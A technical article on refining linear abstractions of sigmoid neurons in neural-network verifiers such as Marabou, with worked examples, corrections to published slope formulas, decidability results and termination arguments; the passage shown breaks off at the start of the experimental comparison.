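Take a sigmoid with inputs from −1 to 4 and a spurious point below the curve at p = 3, where the true value is about 0.9526. The published formula gives β ≈ 0.1623, so the lower bound at input −1 is 0.9526 − 4·0.1623 ≈ 0.303, which is above the true value of 0.269. The bound therefore excludes part of the real network's behaviour, and a verifier that used it could report a false property as proved. The formula in the proof gives β ≈ 0.222, which puts the bound at 0.065, below the true value.

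The published lower-bound formula fails exactly when the tangent to the curve at l passes above the point (p, ρ(p)). In the example, this tangent reaches a height of about 1.06 at p = 3. When the formula fails, the secant from l to p is a valid lower bound, and no valid line through (p, ρ(p)) is closer to the curve on that side. The secant's slope, S(l, p), is 0.171 in the example. A simple repair would be to use the larger of the published slope and S(l, p), which is always sound and never looser than the formula in the proof.

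### How tight the bounds are

Wu and colleagues state that all but two of the slopes for lower bounds are the tightest possible for a line through (p, ρ(p)). The exceptions are the right slope μ when p lies to the left of η, and the left slope in the detour case. The upper bounds have two matching exceptions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a linear or binary search could find better values, and describe their formulas as the best they could find without a search.

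In the first of these cases, though, a search is unnecessary. The steepest valid slope to the right of p is the smallest average slope of the curve between p and any later point x. As x moves to the right, this average first rises and then may fall, because the curve gets steeper up to η and flatter after it. Its smallest value is therefore at one end, and the best choice is

γ = the smaller of ρ′(p) and S(p, u).

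The better slope can tighten the lower bound considerably. For inputs from −1 to 1 and p = −0.5, μ is about 0.197 and the better slope is 0.235. Using the better slope raises the lower bound at the right end of the range from 0.672 to 0.730, close to the sigmoid's true value of 0.731. The better slope also equals ρ′(p), so the two segments form a single tangent and the verifier has one fewer case to consider.

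In the detour case, the tightest left segment is either the secant from l or the line through (p, ρ(p)) that is tangent to the upward-bending part of the curve. The tangent point t has to satisfy ρ′(t) = S(t, p), which has no simple solution for a sigmoid. A binary search can approximate t, as long as any error makes the line steeper.

### How many bounds to add in one round

The *Refine* procedure goes through the S-shaped neurons one at a time:

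1. If the counterexample's point for the neuron lies on the curve, skip the neuron.
2. Otherwise, compute β and γ from l, u, p and q.
3. Add the bound h to the abstraction, as an upper or lower bound.
4. Stop if this round's budget has run out, and otherwise go on to the next neuron.

If the procedure reaches the end without adding a bound, every point was on its curve and the counterexample is real.

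A single bound is enough to exclude a spurious counterexample, even if hundreds of sigmoids have wrong values, because an assignment must satisfy every constraint in the formula. There is always at least one such bound to add. The counterexample already satisfies the affine layers, the ReLUs, the input property and the negated output property, so it can only differ from the real network at an S-shaped neuron.

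However, the solver may return a very similar counterexample. If only one of 784 sigmoids gets a new bound, the solver might correct that one and compensate with small errors in the others. The new bound also limits the output in only one direction. After the refinement in the query about equal inputs, the sigmoid's output at input 0 can no longer exceed 0.5, but it can still be as low as 0.466. A property that limits y from below would need a second refinement at the same input.

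Adding a bound for every wrong neuron can multiply the cases the verifier has to consider. Each bent bound creates two cases, so 30 of them on different neurons allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A good verifier rules out most combinations without checking each one, but its running time can still grow quickly.

Wu and colleagues compromise by raising the limit on new bounds each round. The first round adds at most m bounds, and each later round multiplies the limit by k. They chose m = 30 and k = 2, which did best in their tests, so the limits are 30, 60, 120, 240, 480, 960 and so on. The limit exceeds the 784 sigmoids of an MNIST generator by the sixth round and the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 generator by the eighth, when it reaches 3,840. Once the limit exceeds the number of sigmoids, every sigmoid with a wrong value gets a new bound. An easy query can thus finish with a few dozen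 extra bounds, while a hard one doesn't need hundreds of small rounds.

The budget limits only the number of neurons. The published procedure takes wrong neurons in the order it visits them until it reaches the limit, without ranking them by the size of their error or their effect on the output. A sigmoid for a pixel at the edge of the image could therefore use up part of the budget even if the classifier almost ignores that pixel.

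### Writing a bound as a small network

Some fast verifiers take only neural networks as input, and have no way to accept an extra constraint such as v̂ ≤ h(v). Wu and colleagues therefore show how to express the bound with a LeakyReLU, an activation function that many verifiers support. It keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a constant a ≥ 0:

r(x) = a·x if x ≤ 0, and r(x) = x if x > 0.

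Like h, this function consists of two straight segments. Moving its bend to p and scaling it by γ gives

h(x) = γ·r(x − p) + ρ(p), with a = β/γ.

For x > p, this equals ρ(p) + γ·(x − p). For x ≤ p, the factor γ cancels and leaves ρ(p) + β·(x − p), as required.

This expresses h itself, but the abstraction needs an inequality. The trick is to add a new input s, restricted to s ≤ 0, and to set

v̂ = h(v) + s.

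Since s can be any number up to 0, v̂ can be any number up to h(v), which is the upper bound. A lower bound works the same way with s ≥ 0. The abstraction of the sigmoid then consists of affine maps, a LeakyReLU and an extra input, which tools based on PyTorch or TensorFlow could in principle process.

In the query about equal inputs, β = 0.231 and γ = 0.25, so a = 0.924 and the encoding is v̂ = 0.25·r(v) + 0.5 + s. Wu and colleagues include the factor γ in their general formula for h but leave it out of the step-by-step encoding that follows. Without it, the upper bound at v = −0.5 would be 0.5 − 0.462 = 0.038, which is below the sigmoid's true value of 0.378.

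The encoding needs γ to be positive, which it always is for sigmoid and tanh because their slopes never reach zero. But γ can be very small. If a sigmoid's inputs range from −10 to 10, μ is about 0.000045, and a lower bound that bends just to the left of 0 has a = β/γ of about 5,500. Such large constants could cause numerical problems. Wu and colleagues did not use the encoding in their experiments, so they report no evidence on how well it works.

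### The CEGAR solver in Marabou

In the *Marabou 2.0* paper, Wu and colleagues describe how the refinement loop fits into a complete verifier. Marabou's core, the Engine, has four parts. A preprocessor rewrites and simplifies the query. The network-level reasoner tracks the layers and performs every analysis that depends on them. An SMT solver decides linear and piecewise-linear constraints. An optional interface connects the Engine to external solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs.

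In the refinement loop, the Engine serves as *Prove*, and the CEGAR solver on top of it handles the constraints that the SMT solver cannot treat precisely. The Engine's decision procedures therefore need no special rules for exponentials.

A second module on top of the Engine runs several copies of it in parallel on multiple processors. The case splits that bent bounds create are well suited to this, since the two sides of a bend are independent problems.

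The Marabou project page describes a tool for fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations, which is a narrower scope than the 2024 paper's. The slides of a *Marabou Tutorial* also mark the online documentation of the Python interface as outdated. The paper is therefore the better starting point for applying the method to sigmoid or tanh networks.

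## What does a complete run look like on a network with two neurons?

A network with one input and two sigmoid neurons is small enough to verify by hand. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs:

y = sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x), with x between −2 and 2.

Since sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x), the output is always exactly 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.06. This is obvious from the identity, but the solver works only with lines around each curve, and the identity does not appear among its constraints. With v₁ and v₂ for the inputs of the two neurons and v̂₁ and v̂₂ for their outputs, the query is

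v₁ = x, v₂ = −x, v̂₁ = sigmoid(v₁), v̂₂ = sigmoid(v₂), y = v̂₁ + v̂₂, −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, y > 1.06.

The numbers below are rounded, but each comes from unrounded values.

### The first abstraction

Plain ranges allow each neuron an output of up to 0.881, so they prove only that y ≤ 1.762.

Linear bounds do better. The run starts from the upper line used by DeepPoly, the method that *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) introduced. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) writes out the rule: if the range includes positive inputs, the line passes through the right end of the curve, and its slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. Here both end slopes are 0.105, so each neuron gets the bound

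v̂ ≤ 0.881 + 0.105·(v − 2), or equivalently v̂ ≤ 0.671 + 0.105·v.

Adding the upper bounds for v₁ = x and v₂ = −x cancels the slopes and gives y ≤ 1.342. Each neuron also has a lower line, but it isn't needed here because the property only limits y from above.

A tighter starting line than DeepPoly's would have made refinement unnecessary. CROWN draws its upper line from the left end of the curve to a point where the line is tangent to the curve, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes its bounds as more precise when the range spans zero. In this example, that line has a slope of about 0.204 and gives y ≤ 1.055, which proves the property. However, finding the tangent point requires a search, and the line still could not prove a limit of 1.05.

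### Round 1: the middle of the range

Marabou checks whether the constraints have a solution, so it may return any assignment with y above 1.06. To make the run predictable, we assume that the prover always returns a point where the abstract output is largest. The initial abstraction allows this maximum, y = 1.342, at every x, so we choose x = 0, where both neurons have the value 0.671. The real network gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

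Both values lie above the curve at its inflection point. The slope rules for that case give a secant on the left, with slope (0.5 − 0.119)/2 = 0.190, and a tangent on the right, with slope 0.25. Each neuron therefore gets the new bound

v̂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.190·v if v ≤ 0,

v̂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·v if v > 0.

The old line still applies, and it becomes the tighter of the two where 0.671 + 0.105·v drops below 0.5 + 0.25·v, which happens at v = 1.178. For positive x, the first neuron follows the right-hand part of its bound and the second follows the left-hand part. Their sum is therefore at most

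1 + 0.0596·x for x from 0 to 1.178,

1.1708 − 0.0854·x for x from 1.178 to 2.

The first expression rises and the second falls, so the largest value is 1.070, at x = 1.178. Replacing x with −x only swaps the two neurons, so the abstraction allows the same value at x = −1.178. The next call to the prover would succeed if the property were y ≤ 1.1, but the actual limit of 1.06 requires further refinement.

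This large drop depends on refining both neurons. If only the first neuron got a new bound, both neurons could still reach their old lines for x between 1.178 and 2, so the maximum would stay at 1.342. Wu and colleagues allow up to 30 bounds in the first round, which is enough to refine both.

The choice of x = 0 also helps. If the solver had returned x = 1, which allows the same y of 1.342, refining both neurons there would have lowered the maximum only to 1.297, because the new bounds would be tight near x = 1 but would barely affect negative x. Two runs on the same query can therefore need different numbers of rounds, depending on which counterexamples the solver returns.

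### Rounds 2 and 3: one side at a time

The prover can now return either of two equally good points, x = 1.178 or x = −1.178. Suppose it returns the positive one. The abstraction gives the first neuron a value of 0.794 instead of the true 0.765, and the second 0.276 instead of 0.235. Both need refinement, but with different slopes, because they lie on opposite sides of the inflection point.

The first neuron's input is 1.178. To the left of that point, its new bound has the cautious slope μ = 0.105. To the right it follows the tangent, whose slope is 0.180. The second neuron's input is −1.178. To the left, its bound follows the secant from −2, with slope 0.141. To the right, it follows the line through the true point (−1.178, 0.235) and the starting line's height at input 0:

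(0.671 − 0.235) / 1.178 = 0.370.

The error in Wu and colleagues' published slope table makes no difference here, because the curve is equally steep at both ends of the range.

For positive x, the largest abstract output falls to 1.057, at x = 0.953. For negative x, it stays at 1.070 because the new bounds are looser there than the older ones. At x = −1.178, the first neuron's new bound allows 0.517, while its bound from round 1 limits it to 0.276. The second neuron's new bound allows 1.106, which is more than any sigmoid can output, while its older bounds limit it to 0.794.

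The next counterexample is therefore x = −1.178. Round 3 adds the same two bounds with the neurons swapped, and the maximum for negative x also falls to 1.057. On its fourth call, the prover finds no point with y above 1.06, which proves the property.

The table lists the slopes to the left and right of each bend, and the largest output that the abstraction allows after each round:

| Round | Counterexample | New bound on first neuron | New bound on second neuron | Largest y, x ≥ 0 | Largest y, x ≤ 0 |
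|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | none | 1.342 | 1.342 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 1.342 | at 0: 0.190, 0.25 | at 0: 0.190, 0.25 | 1.070 | 1.070 |
| 2 | x = 1.178, y = 1.070 | at 1.178: 0.105, 0.180 | at −1.178: 0.141, 0.370 | 1.057 | 1.070 |
| 3 | x = −1.178, y = 1.070 | at −1.178: 0.141, 0.370 | at 1.178: 0.105, 0.180 | 1.057 | 1.057 |

The two halves of the range are mirror images, but the procedure has no rule for detecting this, so it runs a separate round for each half. With such a rule, it could add the mirrored bounds in round 2 and make one fewer call to the prover.

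### The final proof

After round 3 there are six bent bounds, which in principle create 2⁶ = 64 combinations of cases. Most are impossible, because both neurons depend on the same x and all the bends lie at x = −1.178, 0 or 1.178. Only four combinations cover more than a single value of x, one for each interval into which these three points divide the range.

Within each stretch, all the constraints are linear, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. For x between 0 and 1.178, three of the upper bounds are enough:

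v̂₁ ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·x (round 1),

v̂₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.1904·x (round 1),

v̂₂ ≤ 0.6708 − 0.3696·x (round 2).

Adding 2/3 of the second bound to 1/3 of the third gives v̂₂ ≤ 0.5569 − 0.2501·x. Adding the first bound almost cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1.057. On the interval from 1.178 to 2, the largest value is about 1.015, and the two negative intervals mirror the positive ones.

Marabou can also record proofs of this kind. For each case, its proof module stores a weighted combination of the linear constraints that contradicts the variables' bounds, and a separate checker can confirm the result. As of the 2024 paper, proof recording works with only some of the tool's features.

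### Tighter limits and tighter slopes

Continuing the run past round 3 gives smaller and smaller gains. The next counterexamples are x = 0.953 and its mirror image, and refining both brings the maximum down to 1.046. Another pair of refinements, at x = 0.771 and x = −0.771, brings it to 1.038. The number of refinements therefore depends heavily on the limit in the property:

| Property | Refinement rounds needed |
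|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.35 | 0 |
| y ≤ 1.1 | 1 |
| y ≤ 1.06 | 3 |
| y ≤ 1.05 | 5 |
| y ≤ 1.04 | 7 |

All five properties are true of the same network. A property with a wide margin can be proved with loose bounds on the curves, while a narrow margin requires tight bounds wherever the errors of the two neurons can add up.

Some of this work comes from the slopes rather than from the loop. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the slope of 0.370 in round 2 is the tightest. A line through (−1.178, 0.235) needs a slope of only about 0.2308 to stay above the curve, and it nearly touches the curve at an input of 0.57. Using this slope in round 2 lowers the maximum for positive x to 1.026. It also lowers the maximum for negative x to 1.0598, because the flatter line still limits the second neuron when its input is positive. Both values are below 1.06, so the proof would end after two refinements instead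 of three. Finding the slope takes a short numerical search, which could require much less computation than another call to the prover on a large network.

### A property that is false

If the property is instead y ≤ 0.99, which is false for every input, the first abstraction stays the same and the prover again returns x = 0 with y = 1.342. The two neuron values of 0.671 are still wrong, but the real network gives y = 1 at x = 0, which is above 0.99. The input is therefore a real violation, and the run can end after one call to the prover, without refinement.

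The *Refine* procedure of Wu and colleagues does not include this check, so it would find 0.671 instead of 0.5 and add bounds. With a prover that always returns the largest output, it would go through the same three rounds as before, even though the first input had already settled the question. Elboher and colleagues' algorithm for merged ReLU neurons does include the check, testing each counterexample on the original network before refining. Adding the check to Marabou should be easy, since Marabou's network-level reasoner can already evaluate concrete inputs.

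This example is the best case for replay, because any input the prover returns would reveal the violation. If a network violated its property only in a small part of the input region, the first few counterexamples might lie outside that part, and refinement would still be needed to lead the prover to a real one.

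## How does the loop end, and can it run forever?

A run can end in three ways. The solver may find that the abstraction allows no violation, which proves the property. The procedure may confirm that a counterexample is real, which refutes the property. Or the run may use up its time or memory and give no answer. The loop of Cimatti and colleagues has an exit for each case. The pseudocode of Wu and colleagues has only the first two exits, though in their experiments they stopped queries after 20 or 30 minutes.

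When a run reaches its limit, its last abstraction may still prove a weaker property. If the two-neuron run had stopped after its first refinement, it would not have settled whether y ≤ 1.06, but its bounds at that point would have proved that y ≤ 1.08.

Wu and colleagues prove that each refinement excludes the counterexample that prompted it. The loop may still run forever, because infinitely many other assignments remain.

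### Comparing a neuron's value with the curve

The *Refine* procedure accepts a counterexample as real only if every sigmoid's output q exactly equals ρ(p), where ρ is the sigmoid function and p is its input. A solver that uses rational arithmetic can almost never find a counterexample that passes this test, because ρ(p) is irrational for every rational p except 0. MathSAT has the same problem with the exponential function.

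Floating-point numbers don't solve the problem. The computer rounds ρ(p) to a nearby number, and linear programming software usually satisfies its constraints only to within about one millionth. Two numbers computed so differently rarely agree in every digit, and when they do, it only shows that the rounded values match.

The obvious remedy is a tolerance τ, so that a neuron passes if q and ρ(p) differ by at most τ. But the procedure may then report a violation that doesn't exist. In the two-neuron run, the second counterexample, at x = 1.178, had neuron values that were too high by 0.030 and 0.040. With a tolerance of 0.05, both neurons would have passed, and the procedure would have reported y = 1.070 as a violation of y ≤ 1.06, even though the real output is 1.

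A smaller tolerance reduces the risk but does not remove it, because small errors add up. If 784 sigmoids each have an error of 10⁻⁶ and feed a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, that neuron's input can be wrong by 0.000784, and later layers may magnify the error. A proof does not have this problem, because it depends only on the bounds being valid.

A tolerance can also leave the loop stuck. If every neuron is within the tolerance but the real network does not violate the property, *Refine* has nothing to tighten. The tolerance then has to shrink during the run, as it does in MathSAT.

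### Replaying the input

Replay does not compare hidden values, because only a counterexample's input matters for deciding whether the property is false. That input can be a real violation even if the hidden values are wrong.

For example, suppose the property for the small network of Isac and colleagues, which has two ReLU neurons and one sigmoid, is that y never exceeds 2.5, and the solver returns the inputs (0.8, 0, 0). The sigmoid then receives 0.8. The upper line from its first abstraction allows an output of 0.692, which makes y = 2.767. The sigmoid's true output is 0.690, so the assignment is spurious. But the real network gives y = 2.760 on the same inputs, which is still above 2.5, so the property is false.

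With exact fractions, the published test could never reach this conclusion, because an output above 2.5 requires a sigmoid input above 0.51 and the test can succeed only when that input is 0. The procedure would keep adding bounds until its budget ran out. Replay takes one pass through the network, which is very little computation compared with a solver call.

*Verisig* shows why it is useful to run the real system after an inconclusive proof. Ivanov and colleagues trained a sigmoid network to drive a simulated car up a hill, and tried to prove that it would earn a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 13 intervals and succeeded on 12. The proof failed for positions between −0.6 and −0.59, possibly because the approximation was too loose. But when they started the car at −0.6, its reward was 88, so the property was false.

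It is not clear whether Marabou replays the counterexamples from its refinement loop on the original network. The *Marabou 2.0* paper by Wu and colleagues mentions using the network-level reasoner's ability to evaluate inputs only for tightening bounds with linear programming, and its description of the CEGAR solver includes no replay. Users can easily replay any counterexample they get themselves.

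Rounding matters in replay only when the output is very close to the limit. To rule out rounding errors, the replay can enclose each sigmoid between two fractions and carry the resulting ranges through the network. In the example above, sigmoid(0.8) lies between 0.6899 and 0.6900, so y lies between 2.7596 and 2.7600. This range proves the violation even though a computer can't represent y exactly.

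### Proving that a solution exists

Cimatti and colleagues use a similar idea for general formulas, which have no layers to evaluate in order. Take the formula

x ≥ 1 and exp(x) ≤ 3.

It has the solution x = 1, but exp(1) is irrational, so the linear solver cannot represent the solution in full. Their check works in three steps:

1. Fix x at the value from the model, here 1.
2. Replace exp(1) with a new variable w, limited to a range that certainly contains the true value, here from 65/24 to 325/119, or about 2.708 to 2.731.
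3. Ask the linear solver for a w in this range that makes the formula false.

No such w exists, because every number in the range is below 3. The formula therefore holds for all of them, including the true value of exp(1), so it has a solution. The procedure has proved this without computing exp(1) exactly.

With this check, MathSAT showed that 72 of the 887 model-checking benchmarks have a solution, compared with 44 without it. The number of formulas it proved to have no solution fell slightly, from 554 to 553 on the model-checking benchmarks and from 221 to 210 on the mathematical ones.

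The check can't confirm every solution. For example, exp(x) = 3 has the solution x = ln 3, but ln 3 is irrational and the check only tries rational numbers. For any rational x, the range for exp(x) contains numbers other than 3, so the check fails however narrow the range becomes.

Networks with two layers of sigmoids have the same problem. The check fixes the input of every sigmoid at a rational number, but the second layer's inputs are sums of the first layer's outputs, which are usually irrational. An equation that sets such a sum equal to a fixed number cannot hold for every value in a range. Replay with ranges avoids this by fixing only the network's inputs and letting the ranges widen from layer to layer.

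### Delta-satisfiability

The solver dReal handles irrational solutions differently. The user chooses a small number δ, and dReal answers either that the formula has no solution or that it is δ-satisfiable, meaning that it has a solution if each constraint may be off by up to δ. The first answer is as strong as the same answer from MathSAT.

The two-neuron network always outputs exactly 1, so the property y ≤ 1.06 is true. With δ = 0.1, the loosened query only requires y to exceed 0.96, so dReal may still return δ-satisfiable. With δ = 0.01, the errors allowed in all the constraints together are too small to close the gap of 0.06, so the only correct answer is that there is no solution.

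A δ-satisfiable result therefore suggests that the property may fail but does not prove it. In the experiments of Cimatti and colleagues, dReal returned this result on 281 of the model-checking benchmarks. Other solvers found that at least 67 of these had a solution and at least 23 had none. In many cases dReal also printed a message that it had reached the limit of its numerical precision, so even δ-satisfiability was doubtful.

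In dReal, the user sets one precision threshold for the whole calculation, while incremental linearization becomes more precise only around the points that the solver returns. The existence check also lets incremental linearization give a definite answer in some cases where dReal cannot.

### How far to trust a proof

Rounding can make a new bound cut off part of the true curve. It can also affect each neuron's range and the linear solver's calculations. If any of these errors excluded the only real violation, the verifier would report a false property as proved.

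A simple precaution is to move every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small amount that exceeds the possible rounding error. Shifting the lines by 10⁻⁶ would hardly weaken most proofs. The refinement could no longer exclude errors smaller than 10⁻⁶, but these matter only when the property has almost no margin. The shift does not protect against rounding inside the linear solver.

Müller, Korovina and Brauße (2021) build a gap into the refinement itself. Their solver, which also uses local linear bounds, picks a value d between the true value and the spurious one, and limits the function to d over a region where it never exceeds d. For a sigmoid with a spurious value of 0.53 at input 0, it could choose d = 0.515. The sigmoid stays below 0.515 for all inputs up to 0.059, so the new constraint would be

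if v ≤ 0.059, then v̂ ≤ 0.515.

The solver can verify that this is safe using only a rough value of the sigmoid. However, the constraint leaves part of the error in place.

Marabou can record proof certificates, which offer stronger protection because a separate program can check them without trusting the solver. In their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues report that a formally verified checker was still under development and that certificates did not yet work with the parallel mode. They describe certificates only for linear and piecewise-linear constraints.

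Such a certificate would not be enough for a run with sigmoids. It can show that the abstraction has no violation, but not that the abstraction covers every behavior of the real network. A checker that accepted a bound from the faulty slope table without checking it could approve a valid certificate for a property that the real network violates.

A complete certificate would therefore also have to show that every bound stays on the correct side of its curve. This is easy to check because it involves only one neuron at a time. On a straight segment with slope β, the gap between the line and the sigmoid is smallest either at an end of the segment or where the curve has the same slope as the line. The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s), so the second case can occur only at

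s = (1 ± √(1 − 4β)) / 2.

The checker needs to test at most four points per segment, using fractions on the safe side of the true values. Testing the left end would have revealed the error in the bound for inputs from −1 to 4. The checker would also need to confirm each neuron's input range, since the slopes depend on it.

### Is there an algorithm that always answers?

A sound and complete verifier for the networks that Isac and colleagues study would answer Tarski's open question about the exponential function. Their proof of this has to overcome a mismatch. A verification query only asks whether suitable values exist, while Tarski's question includes statements with "for all". Isac and colleagues rely on a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie about the function

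e(x) = exp(1 / (1 + x²)).

Any statement with this function in place of the exponential can be mechanically rewritten so that it only asks whether values exist, and an algorithm for these statements would settle Tarski's question. It remains to express e(x) with activation functions. The logarithm described earlier gives multiplication for positive numbers, and Isac and colleagues cover the other cases by treating each combination of signs separately. The equation y = e(x) then becomes

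b = x·x, a·(b + 1) = 1, a = ln y.

Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture says that if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then among those numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. For n = 1, this includes the known fact that e is transcendental. For larger n, it is mostly unproved.

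Schanuel's conjecture matters because an algorithm must be able to tell when two expressions are equal. Computing enough digits will eventually show that two expressions differ, but no number of digits can show that they are equal, so in that case the algorithm needs a theoretical reason to stop. The conjecture limits the ways in which expressions with exponentials can be equal.

*Verisig* applies this result to neural networks. Every query about a sigmoid network with rational weights can be written with exponentials, so the problem is decidable at any depth if Schanuel's conjecture holds. A proof that the problem is undecidable would therefore disprove the conjecture. The general problem that Cimatti and colleagues address also includes sines, and is known to be undecidable.

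**One hidden layer.** For these networks, *Verisig* avoids the conjecture by removing the exponentials. Take the neuron sigmoid(x₁/2 − x₂/3), and let z₁ = e^(−x₁/6) and z₂ = e^(−x₂/6). Then

sigmoid(x₁/2 − x₂/3) = 1 / (1 + z₁³/z₂²) = z₂² / (z₂² + z₁³).

This contains only powers and fractions, and Tarski did find an algorithm that decides statements of that kind. The trick fails with a second sigmoid layer because its inputs are sums of such fractions, and applying the sigmoid to them introduces new exponentials.

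The theorem requires the exponentials of the biases, and of the input limits after scaling, to be rational. The paper calls this condition mild, but no network with a non-zero rational bias meets it. An input between 0 and 1 in the example also fails it, because e^(−1/6) is irrational. The paper argues that tiny changes to the parameters are enough to satisfy the condition, but the algorithm would then decide a slightly different query.

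However, the condition looks unnecessary. If all biases and scaled input limits are fractions with common denominator D, their exponentials are all powers of t = e^(1/D). Tarski's algorithm then reduces the query to checking whether each of finitely many polynomials in t is positive, negative or zero. Since t is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its coefficients are zero, and otherwise computing t to enough digits determines its sign. Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, rational parameters and rational input limits are therefore decidable without the condition. This only shows what is possible in principle, and Wu and colleagues describe the one-layer procedure as too computationally demanding to use.

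**With a tolerance.** Allowing a small error makes the problem much easier in theory. Isac and colleagues show that any query with linear constraints can be turned into the question of whether a somewhat larger network can produce an output of at least 0. For instance, if two conditions hold exactly when a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then both hold exactly when

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0.

Earlier work had shown that this question is NP-complete for activations with limited slope, including sigmoid, when a tolerance is allowed on the final output. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

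*Verisig* gets its δ-decidability guarantee from the tool dReach, but dReach scaled poorly, so the experiments used Flow\*, a faster tool without that guarantee.

### When refinement must end

None of these results says whether the refinement loop itself ends. Neither Cimatti and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues prove that it does. The argument below is a derivation from their construction, not a published theorem. It assumes exact arithmetic, a bounded input region that includes its boundary, fixed ranges for the neurons, and a prover that answers every call. Let the property be y ≤ c. Two further conditions are needed:

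- Each round refines at least the neuron with the largest error.
- No bound has a slope steeper than some fixed number L, which is at least as large as the steepest slope of the curve.

Suppose a neuron gets an upper bound at input p, and in a later round its value is again too high, at input p′. The new error is at most L·|p′ − p|. If p′ is to the right of p, the bound allows a value of at most ρ(p) + L·(p′ − p), and the curve at p′ is at least as high as ρ(p). If p′ is to the left, the bound allows a value of at most ρ(p), and the curve at p′ is at most L·(p − p′) below ρ(p). The same holds for lower bounds.

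Now suppose the run never ends. There are finitely many neurons, so at least one has the largest error infinitely often, and on the same side of the curve. Its inputs all lie between l and u. An infinite sequence in a bounded interval has a convergent subsequence, so some of these inputs get arbitrarily close together, and the neuron's errors at those inputs shrink to zero. Since this neuron had the largest error each time, all the other neurons' errors shrink to zero as well.

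The other variables are also bounded, so we can choose the subsequence so that the whole assignment converges. In the limit, every sigmoid has its true value and all other constraints still hold, so the limit is a real run of the network. Every counterexample had y > c, so the limit has y ≥ c.

The loop therefore proves the property after finitely many rounds if the real network's output stays below c on the whole region, and it can run forever only if that output reaches c somewhere.

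**How many rounds.** The same inequality gives a number. Let m be the margin between c and the largest real output, and let K be a number such that errors of at most τ in the neurons change the output by at most K·τ. Every counterexample then has a neuron with an error above m/K. Two refinements of the same neuron on the same side must be more than m/(K·L) apart, and only so many of them fit between l and u. With n neurons whose ranges have width w, the number of refinement rounds is less than

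2n·(1 + w·K·L/m).

In the two-neuron network, w = 4, K = 2, m = 0.06 and L can be 1/4. At most 34 refinements fit into each neuron's range, and only upper bounds matter, so the limit is 68 rounds, though the actual run took three. In a deep network, K can grow with every layer, and the limit may be far too large to be useful in practice.

### Do the published slopes meet the conditions?

The first condition holds after a few rounds. Wu and colleagues double the number of new bounds each round, so the procedure eventually refines every wrong neuron, including the worst one.

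The second condition fails near the inflection point η. When a spurious value lies below the curve at an input p slightly to the right of η, the formula for the left slope divides by p − η. As p approaches η, the denominator goes to zero but the numerator does not, so the slope grows without limit. The version in the published table, which uses ρ′(l) instead of μ, has the same problem.

This can produce an endless run on a true property. Take the network

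y = sigmoid(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −2 and 2.

Its smallest output is 0.5, at x = 0, so the property y ≥ 0.4 holds with a margin of 0.1. The first lower line is 0.329 + 0.105·x. Suppose the solver always gives the sigmoid a value of 0.35 and returns these inputs:

| Input x | Left slope of the new bound | Lowest value it allows at the next input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 0.349 |
| 0.01 | 17.3 | 0.347 |
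| 0.001 | 171 | 0.346 |

Each bound is so steep that it still allows 0.35 at the next input. The pattern can continue forever, with the error staying near 0.15, so the published slopes do not rule out an endless run. A real solver is unlikely to return exactly this sequence, and if it returned x = 0 even once, the new bound would complete the proof.

The repair is to cap the slope at ρ′(η), which is 1/4 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh. A line within this cap is sound because the curve is never steeper than that. All the other slopes in the tables already stay within the cap, so L = ρ′(η) works for every bound. With the repair, the first refinement at x = 0.1 is enough to prove the property. In the two-neuron run, round 2 used a slope of 0.370. A slope of 0.25 would have lowered the largest output for positive x to 1.030 rather than 1.057.

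### Properties without a margin

The argument gives no guarantee when the largest real output is exactly c. In the two-neuron network, y ≤ 1 holds with no margin, and the loop can never prove it. After any finite number of refinements, the upper bounds consist of finitely many straight pieces, which touch the curves at only finitely many points. At every other input, the abstraction allows an output above 1.

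The loop might also run forever when the property is false, even with replay. The solver's counterexamples might cluster around an input where the output is exactly c, while the real violations lie elsewhere, and each replay would then fail.

A small tolerance δ solves both problems. The solver looks for violations of the weaker property y ≤ c + δ, and replay checks each input against the original limit c. If the run never ended, the inputs would have a subsequence converging to a point where the real output is at least c + δ. The network is continuous, so the replayed outputs near that point would exceed c, and replay would stop the run. With bounded slopes and exact arithmetic, the loop therefore always ends, either with a proof that y ≤ c + δ or with a real input where y > c. If the largest output lies between c and c + δ, both answers are correct, and the result depends on which counterexamples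 the solver returns.

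## How much did refinement gain in experiments?

A refinement loop that is certain to end may still take far too long, so the practical test is how much more a verifier can prove with refinement in a fixed time. The main evidence dates from 2022, and Wu and colleagues presented it at an IEEE conference in February 2023.

### A generator as part of the property

Most robustness queries let each pixel change by up to some ε. Fog changes an image differently, and no simple formula describes every foggy version of a photograph. Wu and colleagues therefore train a generator on clean images and copies that ordinary image-processing code has altered by random amounts. The generator belongs to a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network that learns how a given image x may vary. Two smaller networks compute a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each of eight latent numbers, which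 control the alteration. The region to verify is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where G is the generator and z is a list of eight numbers. A larger δ makes the region larger and the proof harder.

The networks are small. In the smallest MNIST pair, the generator has one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs and an output layer of 784 sigmoids, and the classifier has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Together they have about 343,000 weights and biases. The CIFAR-10 generators have 3,072 output sigmoids, but their classifiers have only two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 neurons. In all these pairs the sigmoids are in a single layer, so relaxation errors can't build up from one sigmoid to the next.

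### Fixed lines against refined ones

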